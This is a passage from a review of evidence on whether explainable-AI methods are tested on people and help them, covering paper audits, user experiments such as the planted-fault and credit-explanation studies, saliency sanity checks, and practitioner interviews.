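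Suh and colleagues reject most of this. They compare an untested explanation method to a drug that a company sells because the biology looks promising. They answer the objection that human participants are biased or unrepresentative by saying the same is true of the datasets everyone uses to test accuracy. They make an exception for work that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries, since experts can check the discoveries directly.

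The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. A developer doesn't need users to support the claim that a heat map shows which pixels the model used. But the claim that the map helps radiologists find tumours is about radiologists, so scrambling or deleting can't test it.

### How many papers include a user study

Of the 312 papers that introduced a method, 22% included a user study. The yearly share stayed near 20% while other kinds of testing became more common. Small earlier audits found less testing. Nauta and colleagues mention one by Nunes and Jannach in which only 21% of 190 papers contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. Suh and colleagues cite another, by Miller and colleagues, in which none of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI included empirical testing.

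The 22% in the older audit is about twice the 11% at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Part of the gap could come from the denominator, because Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method. To see how much this could explain, suppose that every user study Gemini found was in one of the 77% of papers that mainly propose a method. The share among those papers would be

$$\frac{0.106}{0.77}\approx 0.14$$

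which still falls well short of 22%.

The choice of conferences probably explains more. The older audit also covered conferences on vision, language, data mining and web search. When Moshkovitz and colleagues ran their questions on 2025 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language conference, 19% and 20% had a user study. Both figures may rest on fewer papers than stated. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they analysed 79 CVPR papers, but no whole number of papers out of 79 gives the 19.2% in their results, since 15 would be 19.0% and 16 would be 20.3%. The figure matches 5 papers out of 26, and nearly all the other CVPR shares also fit a base of 26. The ACL shares fit a base of 56 instead of the stated 108. If the 19% comes from only 26 vision papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 38%.

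A real decline is possible too. Work on the internals of neural networks makes up a large part of the recent sample, and its authors often have no end user in mind. The two audits can't show whether the decline is real, because they also differ in who did the coding.

The lowest figure comes from Suh and colleagues, who started from the 18,254 papers in their Scopus search. They didn't read all of these. They ran a second search that also required the title or abstract to contain "human", "user" or a similar word just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers. Three people scored each one, and the team set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 109 had no human evaluation and 128 did. The headline figure is therefore

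$$\frac{128}{18{,}254}\approx 0.70\%$$

The division is correct, but it treats the 18,001 papers that nobody read as having no human study. That is reasonable only if authors who test on people nearly always use one of the required phrases in the title or abstract. The list of words omits "study" and "participants", so an abstract reading "we ran a user study with 40 participants" would not have qualified, even though "user study" is the usual name for such a test. The term appears in the subtitle of *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), which reviews 97 papers with human evaluations, and Moshkovitz and colleagues use it in their question to Gemini. Other authors will have described their user study only in the body of the paper.

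Another audit gives a rough idea of how many studies the search missed. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers that contain user studies. That is nearly five times as many as the 128. Setting it against the Scopus total gives

$$\frac{607}{18{,}254}\approx 3.3\%$$

The 607 papers come from a different sample, and some may not be among the 18,254, so this isn't an estimate of the true share. But it casts doubt on the headline claim. One per cent of 18,254 is about 183 papers, so "fewer than 1%" can be true only if at most 182 of the 607, or 30%, are in the Scopus set.

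The conference audits also suggest that Suh and colleagues undercounted user studies. In the older audit, 22% of 312 papers, or about 69, included user studies. In the newer one, 10.6% of 617 did, or about 65. The total of about 134 is more than Suh and colleagues found in the whole literature, yet both samples come from a handful of AI conferences and exclude those on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. A few of the recent papers may have appeared too late for the Scopus search, and Gemini may have miscounted, but the comparison doesn't need to be exact.

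| Audit | Papers in the denominator | How the audit found user studies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method, twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | people read the main text | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explaining models, three conferences | a language model looked for a claim | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 hits from a database search | keywords in title or abstract, then people read 253 papers | 0.7% |
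| Suh and colleagues | the 237 on-topic papers they read | people read the papers | 54% |

The 54% in the last row is no better than the 0.7% as a general figure, because Suh and colleagues chose the papers in that row for containing words that suggest testing on people.

Suh and colleagues acknowledged that their search might be far off, but noted that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. That remark summarizes their evidence better than their title does. Together, the audits suggest that user studies appear in roughly 10 to 20% of explainable AI papers at leading AI conferences, and probably in at least a few per cent of the wider literature. All of these figures support the complaint that most methods are published without being tested on people.

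### What the user studies are like

The number of user studies doesn't measure their quality. Suh and colleagues identified 128 papers with human evaluations, of which 13 didn't report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Many didn't describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors, which matters because colleagues may want the method to do well. Some recruited students to judge tools meant for doctors or pilots, while others used experts but recruited only two or three.

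The questions could also be so weak that a good result was very likely. Suh and colleagues describe studies that simply asked participants whether they found the output explainable, and others that compared the new method with an alternative full of grammatical or logical errors.

Nauta and colleagues recorded whether each user study tested domain experts in a real application or lay people on a simplified task. Only 23% tested experts, which comes to about 16 of the 312 papers, or 5%. Lay participants are adequate for some purposes, such as finding out whether people can read a certain type of chart, but they can't show whether a fraud investigator would make better decisions with it.

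Pičulin and colleagues found similar faults in their larger sample of 607 papers. By their analysis, most fall short in areas such as reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline and the use of placebo explanations. They also judge that the studies poorly reflect real users and their work settings.

A baseline is the result people get without the explanation. Suppose loan officers who see a model's prediction and a SHAP chart make the right decision in 80% of cases, while a second group who see only the prediction get 82% right. The chart then hasn't improved their decisions. Including the second group costs money and can show that the explanation doesn't help, so researchers may be tempted to leave it out.

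A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model's reasoning, such as a chart of random bars or a sentence saying that the system reached its decision by analysing the applicant's data. Researchers use placebos to control for the possibility that people may respond to being given any explanation at all, which an ordinary baseline doesn't do. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), a report of early work on how researchers evaluate explanations, aims to show that almost any explanation raises satisfaction compared with none, unless it is obviously false.

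In a hypothetical study, users rate a system 3.0 out of 5 without explanations, 4.0 with the new method and 3.9 with random bars as a placebo. Without the placebo group, researchers would credit the method with the full one-point gain, although it accounts for only 0.1. They can't rule out a result like this in any study that lacks a placebo group. The problem is more serious when they measure satisfaction or trust than when they measure correct decisions, because random bars are unlikely to help anyone spot an error.

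The share of papers with a user study is therefore an upper limit on the share with good evidence that a method helps people. None of the audits gives the latter share, but judging by what Pičulin and colleagues found, it may be much smaller.

### Cancer imaging

Audits of AI conferences mostly cover the people who invent methods. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) looked at people who apply them. They searched PubMed, a biomedical database, and Scopus for studies from 2017 to 2024 that used explainable AI on scans such as CT, MRI and mammograms. They excluded studies of microscope slides or skin photographs, and studies that mentioned explainability without describing what they did. Of 2,715 records, 371 studies remained, more than half of them from 2024. Three reviewers divided the reading, and a fourth checked ten random studies from each batch.

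Of the 371 studies, 178 (48%) reported no check that their explanations, such as heat maps or feature rankings, were accurate or useful. Of the 193 that reported some validation, 104 had an expert or another user assess the explanations, 74 used a mixture of approaches, 10 relied on quantitative metrics and 8 compared the explanations with clinical knowledge. These groups overlap slightly.

On these figures, medical researchers involve people more often than machine-learning researchers do. Experts or users assessed the explanations in at least 28% of all the studies, and in more if some of the mixed approaches included them. One likely reason is that a team working on mammograms often already includes a radiologist. But the 28% isn't comparable with the 11% or the 22% for user studies, because "expert or user-based" validation covers a radiologist looking over a few heat maps as well as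 a controlled experiment.

Inspecting heat maps by eye is also a poor test of an explanation. When the bright area falls on healthy tissue, the radiologist can't tell whether the model relied on the wrong area or the map shows the wrong area. When it falls on the tumour, the map may still be following a visible outline, like the maps that resembled an edge detector. Even a correct map may be no help. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found but gives no information about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next.

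These studies used quantitative metrics less often than the AI conference papers did. Even if every mixed approach included one, only 84 of the 371 studies (23%) would have used one, compared with 58% of the method papers in the older audit. A standard method still needs testing when it is applied to a new model and new data, because a method that was faithful to one model on photographs of animals may not be faithful to another on CT scans. Applied researchers may skip this step because they feel that the method's inventors have already tested it.

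### Tested tools and used tools

An audit of papers can't establish whether a well-tested tool ends up in use, because it covers only what was published, and use may depend on things that no paper reports. A hospital might ignore a carefully tested method because its imaging software can't display the output, while an untested method can spread because it comes in a free library with clear instructions. In the questionnaire that accompanied their audit, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that more respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement than because it had rigorous research behind it.

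If few papers report a sound user study, as the audits suggest, then most practitioners who adopt a method do so without published evidence that it helps people like them. A bank might run its own trial first and never publish it, so readers of the literature couldn't distinguish it from a bank that ran no trial.

The cancer-imaging review comes closest to recording testing and use together. Fotopoulos and colleagues noted whether each team had built its model into a decision support system, software that clinicians consult when choosing a diagnosis or treatment. Only 45 of the 371 studies (12%) reported doing so, and few of the systems reached clinical use. The published totals don't show how many of those 45 had validated their explanations. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 45, since 193 of the 371 studies had some validation and 178 had none.

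## Experiments on whether the tools help their users

User studies of explanation tools are rare and often weak, but a few are large or careful enough to provide evidence on whether the tools help people. Other experiments have no participants and test whether a tool's output depends at all on the model it is supposed to explain. The results are mostly discouraging, although in some of the worst failures the tool's chart was correct and people misread it.

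### Data scientists and a dataset with planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested data scientists on problems like those they meet at work. They asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong when they build models, and listed six problems. They then added these problems to a public dataset from the 1994 US census, which records each person's age, education and occupation, and whether they earned more than $50,000.

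Eleven participants, also from a large technology company, each received a model trained on this data, a tool for explaining the model and a short tutorial. Five used SHAP on a model made of many decision trees. Six used a generalized additive model (GAM), an inherently interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can look at the curve for age by itself. The two models were about equally accurate.

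One of the planted faults worked like this:

1. The researchers took 10% of the records of people who earned over $50,000 and changed the age to 38, the average in the dataset. This imitates a common shortcut, in which someone fills in missing ages with the average.
2. They trained the model on the altered data. Suppose the data had contained 250 real 38-year-olds, of whom 75 (30%) were high earners. If the change moved another 250 high earners to age 38, then 325 out of 500 (65%) would now be high earners. The model would learn that being 38 goes with a high income, which is false.
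3. They produced the tool's charts, in which the effect of age spiked at 38.
4. They asked each participant how age related to income. An answer counted as finding the fault if it mentioned any confusion, suspicion or need for more testing.

Four of the eleven participants found the altered ages. The chart showed the spike, but most participants accepted it. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, got the same pattern as SHAP and took this as confirmation, although the test was bound to show that pattern because it used the same altered ages.

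| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Average age filled in for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to guide improvements | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the counts in the table give 2.6. Even the lower figure overstates how much the tools helped, because the two problems that most people noticed hardly required a chart. For one of them, the researchers just asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today. Participants noticed the other four problems in 11 of 44 attempts, or 25%.

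No participants looked for the faults without a tool, so the study can't show whether 25% is better or worse than people would have managed on their own. For most of these participants, having a correct chart was not enough to find the faults.

Kaur and colleagues then ran an online survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, as they should have, but they didn't rate it as significantly less ready for deployment. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

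When asked what the score on the chart for a single prediction represented, only 5.6% of participants accurately described it, and 54.6% showed no understanding. They often mistook it for the model's prediction. GAM users read their charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP users, which gives some support to Rudin's advice to use readable models.

People with more machine-learning experience also read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But experience was only weakly related to doubts about the explanations. Kaur and colleagues call the correlation of −0.17 strong, but it accounts for about 3% of the variation. The study is several years old and tested people who were mostly new to the dataset. A data scientist who has used SHAP every week since then might do better.

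### A visible formula for apartment prices

An inherently interpretable model should at least help people see when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The participants were members of the public recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model.

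The model was a simple formula with either two inputs or eight. The two-input version started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments and formulas so that the predictions were the same in every group, except for one unusual apartment. That way, any difference in behaviour would come from the presentation.

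In the first experiment, 1,250 people each considered twelve apartments. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The results for the ten ordinary apartments were:

| What participants saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average error in estimating the price |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula visible | $132,000 | $233,000 |
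| Eight inputs, formula visible | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | not applicable | $331,000 |

Showing participants the model's two-input formula made the model much easier to predict, cutting their prediction error by 36% compared with the same model with its formula hidden. But their own price estimates were no better. Understanding the formula didn't lead them to follow the model more closely, even though doing so would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

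The last two apartments were unusual. One had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet, and the formula overvalued it because of all the bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who couldn't, even though they should have been best placed to spot the error. The effect was small, about 0.19 standard deviations judging by the reported test statistic. It was larger, about 0.34, when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices typical of the United States.

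Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at and that people anchored on the first number they had written down. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned there was a model, and the harm from the visible formula disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. According to the study's 2018 preprint, the visible formula again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

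A lender or hospital could copy both remedies by asking staff to commit to a judgement first and by flagging unusual cases. But the warning in the experiment was unrealistically good because the researchers already knew where the model would fail. A real system would need another way to detect unusual cases.

The researchers themselves benefited from the visible formula. They designed the apartment with three bathrooms after seeing in the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they note that this kind of debugging would have been harder with a black box. They had a reason to look for weaknesses, knew how to read a regression formula and could take their time. Members of the public working through twelve apartments for a flat fee had none of these advantages. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people who use a model's predictions than about people who build or audit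 one.

### Credit refusals explained to consumers

The largest of the recent experiments tested explanations on consumers. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment with 8,860 UK adults. Each judged five decisions on invented credit applications and earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals.

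The researchers gave each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants, but not how the algorithm used any of this. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had considered, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision.

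The table shows the percentage of people who judged each decision correctly when given the list of data, and the change in percentage points with each of the other explanations.

| Decision | List of data | Factors | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
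| Refusal based on only one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

People became worse at noticing that the algorithm's logic was bad as the explanation revealed more of it. In the last wrongful refusal, the algorithm had ignored an annual income of £280,000. Only 31% of those who saw the exact rule challenged this decision, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

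Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. The results for one refusal fit this idea. It relied on a record of a debt collection account that the applicant had never had, an error people can find by comparing the explanation with the facts. In that case, the fuller explanations did no harm and two of them helped slightly.

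Another possible cause is that the list of data drew attention to the fact the algorithm had ignored. The list compared everything about the applicant, including income, with past applicants, while the other explanations covered only factors the algorithm had considered. But this can't explain why adding the exact rule lowered correct judgements from 71% to 59% for the refusal based on one factor, because the groups with and without the rule otherwise saw the same information.

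People also preferred the explanations that made them perform worse. Among those who saw the list of data, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and 62% said they had enough information. Both figures were higher in every other group, and 78% of those who saw the exact rule said they had enough information. A lender that chose an explanation by customer preference could easily pick the one that left customers least able to contest a mistake.

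Every group in the experiment got an explanation, because Belton and colleagues thought that judging decisions with no information would not be informative. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the explanations is better than none. The applicants were imaginary, and the researchers used their own simplified model of missed payments to determine which decisions were wrong. Someone who has just been refused a real loan may study the explanation harder, and will know more about their own finances than any form records.

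### Tasks where explanations helped

Several members of the team behind the experiment with planted faults later obtained a more encouraging result. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, built a tool around the "weight of evidence", which measures how far a piece of evidence shifts the odds of a conclusion:

$$\text{weight of evidence}=\log\frac{\text{odds after the evidence}}{\text{odds before the evidence}}$$

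Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having flu, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a fever doubles the odds to 2 to 9, the chance rises to about 18%, and the fever's weight of evidence is log 2. The tool reports a weight of evidence for each input or group of inputs, separately from how common each outcome was to begin with.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had ten machine-learning practitioners try an explanation tool, and most used it successfully to answer questions about a model. Some struggled with the idea of a starting probability. The researchers designed the study to find out which form of presentation people preferred, so it didn't compare the tool with another tool or with no tool. It shows that practitioners can learn to use the tool, but not that it improves their work.

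Orgad and colleagues collect some cases with measured gains. Koh and Liang used their influence estimates to find mislabelled training examples, and correcting for those examples improved accuracy. In 2025, Agia and colleagues applied the same family of methods to robots that learn from demonstrations. They identified the harmful demonstrations and matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the original training data. In the same year, Schut and colleagues used a concept-based method to find new chess concepts that human players could learn.

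In the two cases about training data, the developer can act on the explanation by removing the suspect examples, then retrain the model and measure whether it improves. The participants who looked at the spike at age 38 had to judge whether it was suspicious, and they got no feedback when they were wrong. This difference may be a large part of why explanations helped in one setting and not in the other. If so, a developer cleaning a dataset has more to gain from these methods than a manager who wants reassurance about a finished model.

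### Heat maps from scrambled models

Some explanations barely depend on the model, so they would be useless even to someone who interpreted them perfectly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether several methods that produce heat maps of images have this problem.

The simplest of these methods calculates the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variation that discards negative values as it works back through the network, and usually produces a cleaner picture. GradCAM makes a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Guided GradCAM multiplies the outputs of guided backpropagation and GradCAM.

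Adebayo and colleagues first randomised the network's learned weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not, even though the network could no longer recognise anything.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might carry the label "coat". They trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of these images, which it could do only by memorising them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They point out that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanation stayed the same, it can't have explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

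Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value gave misleading results. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value zero, so they are zero in the map too, whatever the network has learned. The digit's outline therefore appears on the map even after the labels have been shuffled. The sign of each pixel's contribution did change, but an analyst who looked only at the shape could mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

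*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the conclusions drawn from these tests, because it found that the results depend on the images used. The researchers made pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so they knew which object each map should highlight. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The researchers saw no reason, based on this kind of test, to prefer one method over the other.

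Someone debugging a network on ordinary photographs still can't rely on guided backpropagation, because its maps of such photographs stayed the same after the network had lost everything it had learned. But the reply does undermine any general ranking of the methods. A hospital that chose its heat-map software from the 2018 results would reject guided backpropagation, while one that used the 2021 results would have no such reason to reject it. Neither hospital could tell from those results how the method would perform on its own scans.

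### Different methods applied to the same prediction

Running several explanation methods may not spare a practitioner from choosing between them, because the methods can disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed.

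The interviewees mostly ignored the exact numbers, since different methods use different scales. They looked at which inputs came out on top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The simplest is the share of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{\text{number of inputs in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

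Suppose one method explains a loan refusal by debt, income, missed payments and account age, in that order. Another gives debt, missed payments, income and postcode. The methods share three of their top four inputs, so feature agreement is 0.75. Only debt has the same rank in both lists, so a stricter measure that also requires the same rank gives 0.25.

Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four real datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. This happened with different types of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

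Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The credit model from the SHAP example gave a score of 50 with neither income nor debt known, 60 with only income, 45 with only debt and 65 with both. There are at least three reasonable ways to define each input's contribution.

| Way of measuring the contribution | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the input from the complete application | +20 | +5 |
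| Add the input to an empty application | +10 | −5 |
| Average over both orders, as SHAP does | +15 | 0 |

All three rows describe the same model correctly, but debt raises the score, lowers it or has no effect, depending on the question. One interviewee had met this kind of conflict. In one explanation, a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and in another it counted towards granting it. The interviewee concluded that the prediction could be trusted under the first explanation but not under the second. That conclusion is wrong if the two explanations were answers to different questions.

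Disagreement between the methods is therefore stronger evidence against the way people use them than against the methods themselves. A data scientist who doesn't know what question each method answers can't tell whether conflicting explanations mean a method is faulty, and can choose whichever explanation supports a decision already made.

### Steering and searching inside language models

Researchers who study the internals of language models have also begun to build shared tests. One practical aim is steering, which means changing how a model behaves, such as making its answers more formal. A developer uses an interpretability method to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to formality, then pushes the activations that way while the model runs. The obvious alternatives are to ask for formal answers in the prompt or to finetune the model (train it further) on formal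 examples.

According to Orgad and colleagues, the 2025 benchmark AxBench showed that prompting and finetuning often do better than interpretability methods. This gives a company that only wants formal answers a good reason not to use an interpretability tool. A prompt takes a minute to write and works even on a model that the company rents and can't look inside.

However, steering tests how well a method controls a model, and a method that controls it poorly could still describe it well. Prompting is also no substitute for checking whether a model has a hidden flaw. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can audit a model for backdoors, hidden triggers that set off unwanted behaviour, by testing its answers alone. AxBench's result is about developers who want a particular behaviour, and is weak evidence about whether the tools help auditors.

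Research on a model's internals may also improve the methods that compete with interpretability tools. Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability findings inspired representation finetuning, a method of adapting models introduced in 2024. They also cite Casper and colleagues, who that same year used findings about internal representations to design a new form of training that disturbs those representations while the model learns. This training removed backdoors and made models more robust. Developers who train a model this way benefit from interpretability research even if they never look at an explanation.

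The evidence on sparse autoencoders is also more favourable when the goal is a specific change to a model. Orgad and colleagues list editing methods based on them among their examples of interpretability work with a demonstrated use. These methods use the features an autoencoder finds to alter the model's behaviour or knowledge without retraining the whole model. A demonstration by a method's developers is still weaker evidence than a comparison run by others, because the developers also choose the task and the alternatives.

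The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also from 2025, deals with an earlier stage of the work. It compares methods for finding the circuit, the part of a network that carries out a given task, and methods for finding where the network represents a particular intermediate quantity, such as the result of comparing two items when it sorts a list. Researchers had worked on both problems for years without a common way to compare their methods. A developer could learn from the scores which method finds the right component, but not whether finding it saves any time when something goes wrong.

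### Poor results and continued use

These experiments show how people or methods perform on a task that the researchers set. They can't establish that practitioners avoid the tools because the tools don't work well enough, since practitioners may have reasons unrelated to performance.

However, the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed still used their methods in their daily work, even though they had often seen them disagree. In the experiment with the planted faults, several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One told Kaur and colleagues that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". People who judge a tool by its popularity are unlikely to abandon it because of poor results in a study they haven't read.

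Two of the eleven participants lost faith in their tool. One had used SHAP without trouble until realizing that the scores didn't mean what they seemed to, and then wanted to go back and check every answer. The other objected that the GAM's charts were only pictures, with no interpretation. Both lost faith because the output was hard to understand, and neither knew how many of the planted faults they had missed.

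## What practitioners say in interviews and questionnaires

Researchers have mostly studied whether people use explanation tools at work by asking them. The practitioners who answered often use explanation methods, chiefly to check a model before release, and rarely share explanations with the people the model affects. But the samples range from 10 people to about 50, and several studies recruited people because they had experience with explanations. The answers are therefore better evidence of how and why people use the tools than of how many do.

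### The first interview studies

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly 50 people from about 30 organisations. They believed they were the first to study how organisations use explanation methods in their own work. About 30 interviewees, from some 20 organisations, described what their organisations had deployed. This group included executives, engineers and professors who had advised companies, and most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. The other 20 or so were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools.

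Feature attribution was by far the most common method, usually as Shapley values. A firm that explains credit models for lenders had also tried LIME, but found the results didn't match human intuition. Other organisations used counterfactuals or heat maps of video frames. More than half of the organisations favoured Koh and Liang's influence functions for tracing a prediction back to training examples, but only one had deployed them.

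Bhatt and colleagues found that most deployed explanations served engineers debugging or checking a model, rather than the people affected by it. Of the eight selected deployments they list, five gave explanations to engineers, and one each to loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None gave them to borrowers or policyholders. However, the study defines an "end user" as someone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which would include the loan officers, so it is clearer to say that explanations rarely left the organisation.

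At the lenders, for example, risk analysts read the Shapley values before a model goes live to check whether it relies on the inputs a person would use. It is less clear what loan applicants learn. Bhatt and colleagues write that customer-support staff can use the values to tell people what went into a decision, but they also write that the firm only hopes to show end users such explanations eventually.

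Some organisations wanted to do more with explanations but ran into technical problems. One in the insurance industry hoped to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. The influence functions needed for this took too long to compute. When the engineers computed them anyway, many of the influential customers turned out to be outliers who affected everyone's premium.

A company that detects drivers' facial expressions used heat maps to find out why its model detected smiles that weren't there. This worked on very small datasets, but the company couldn't combine the maps from 100 million video frames, because a given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a car window in the next. SHAP values for income can be averaged over many loan applicants because the average still describes the effect of income. The company also had a model for raised cheeks that relied on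 the mouth, because cheeks rise when people smile. It deals with such problems partly by training a separate model for each sign of drowsiness, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and combining them with a simple model that engineers can read.

Other obstacles had less to do with computing. Three organisations were concerned about privacy because an explanation can reveal something about the model or its training data. Explanations often contradicted what experts believed, so some organisations had an expert check them before showing them to users. Organisations also lacked a way to decide what they wanted an explanation for. One research scientist said that higher-ups had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and sometimes it became a formality.

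Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, including banks, healthcare firms and social media companies. They divide the people involved into builders, who develop a model; breakers, who check it using their knowledge of medicine, business or law; and consumers, who make decisions with it. These groups negotiate what counts as understanding the model well enough, from before training until after release.

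Before building anything, data scientists at banks asked business analysts which inputs made sense. A data scientist in healthcare found that a list of the ten most important inputs didn't help doctors, who wanted to see the five things they always looked at. Sales staff at lenders were often keener than customers to know why a model had refused a loan, because they wanted to turn refusals into approvals.

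Explanations could also give builders more freedom in choosing a model. One data scientist gained this freedom after giving the internal audit, legal and compliance teams plots and other material, which led them to trust the work. An explanation used this way influences a decision even if nobody finds a fault in the model.

Many interviewees had tried LIME and SHAP but were generally uneasy about both. One said LIME gave very different results depending on the random seed, and that SHAP was consistent but still only an estimate. Interviewees also ranked inputs by importance, built test cases and compared versions of a model. A head of machine learning reassured users by constraining the model in advance so that a better exam score could never count against anyone. A survey about explanation software could miss that kind of work.

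The interviewees complained that tools from academia weren't robust, didn't fit their companies' systems or couldn't handle the volume of data. Few tools helped them compare models, which they did constantly, or find out why a model already in use had started to go wrong. Builders also struggled to judge what their colleagues didn't know.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't interview people in every role they describe. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so the study's account of what auditors and loan staff need comes mostly from the people who build models for them.

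### A questionnaire with 34 answers

Moshkovitz and colleagues provide more recent figures from a questionnaire that accompanied their audit of papers. They asked people to describe a recent project that involved an explanation method. Of the 43 who replied, nine had used only inherently interpretable models. The main results cover only the other 34.

| Answer | Respondents out of 34 | Share | 95% interval |
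|---|---|---|---|
| Found the method at least moderately helpful | 26 | 76.5% | 60–88% |
| Used feature attribution | 24 | 70.6% | 54–83% |
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 | 52.9% | 37–69% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44.1% | 29–61% |
| Had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 15 | 44.1% | 29–61% |
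| Had trouble fitting the method into their workflow or system | 13 | 38.2% | 24–55% |
| Chose the method for its research backing | 10 | 29.4% | 17–46% |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 3 | 8.8% | 3–23% |

The intervals are wide because 34 is a small number. A 95% interval contains the true shares that are reasonably compatible with the answers. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ people, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) is

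$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

With 15 out of 34, this gives 0.447 ± 0.158, so the share of such users who don't know how to check an explanation could be anywhere from roughly 29% to 61%. Even the gap between the 18 people who cited ease of use and the 10 who cited research backing could be due to chance, if few people gave both reasons.

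The formula also assumes a random sample, which this was not. Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked in academia and six in industry. The published totals don't separate the two groups, so the 15 people who couldn't check an explanation might include all six from industry or none of them. The questionnaire is better evidence about researchers who use explanation methods than about banks or hospitals.

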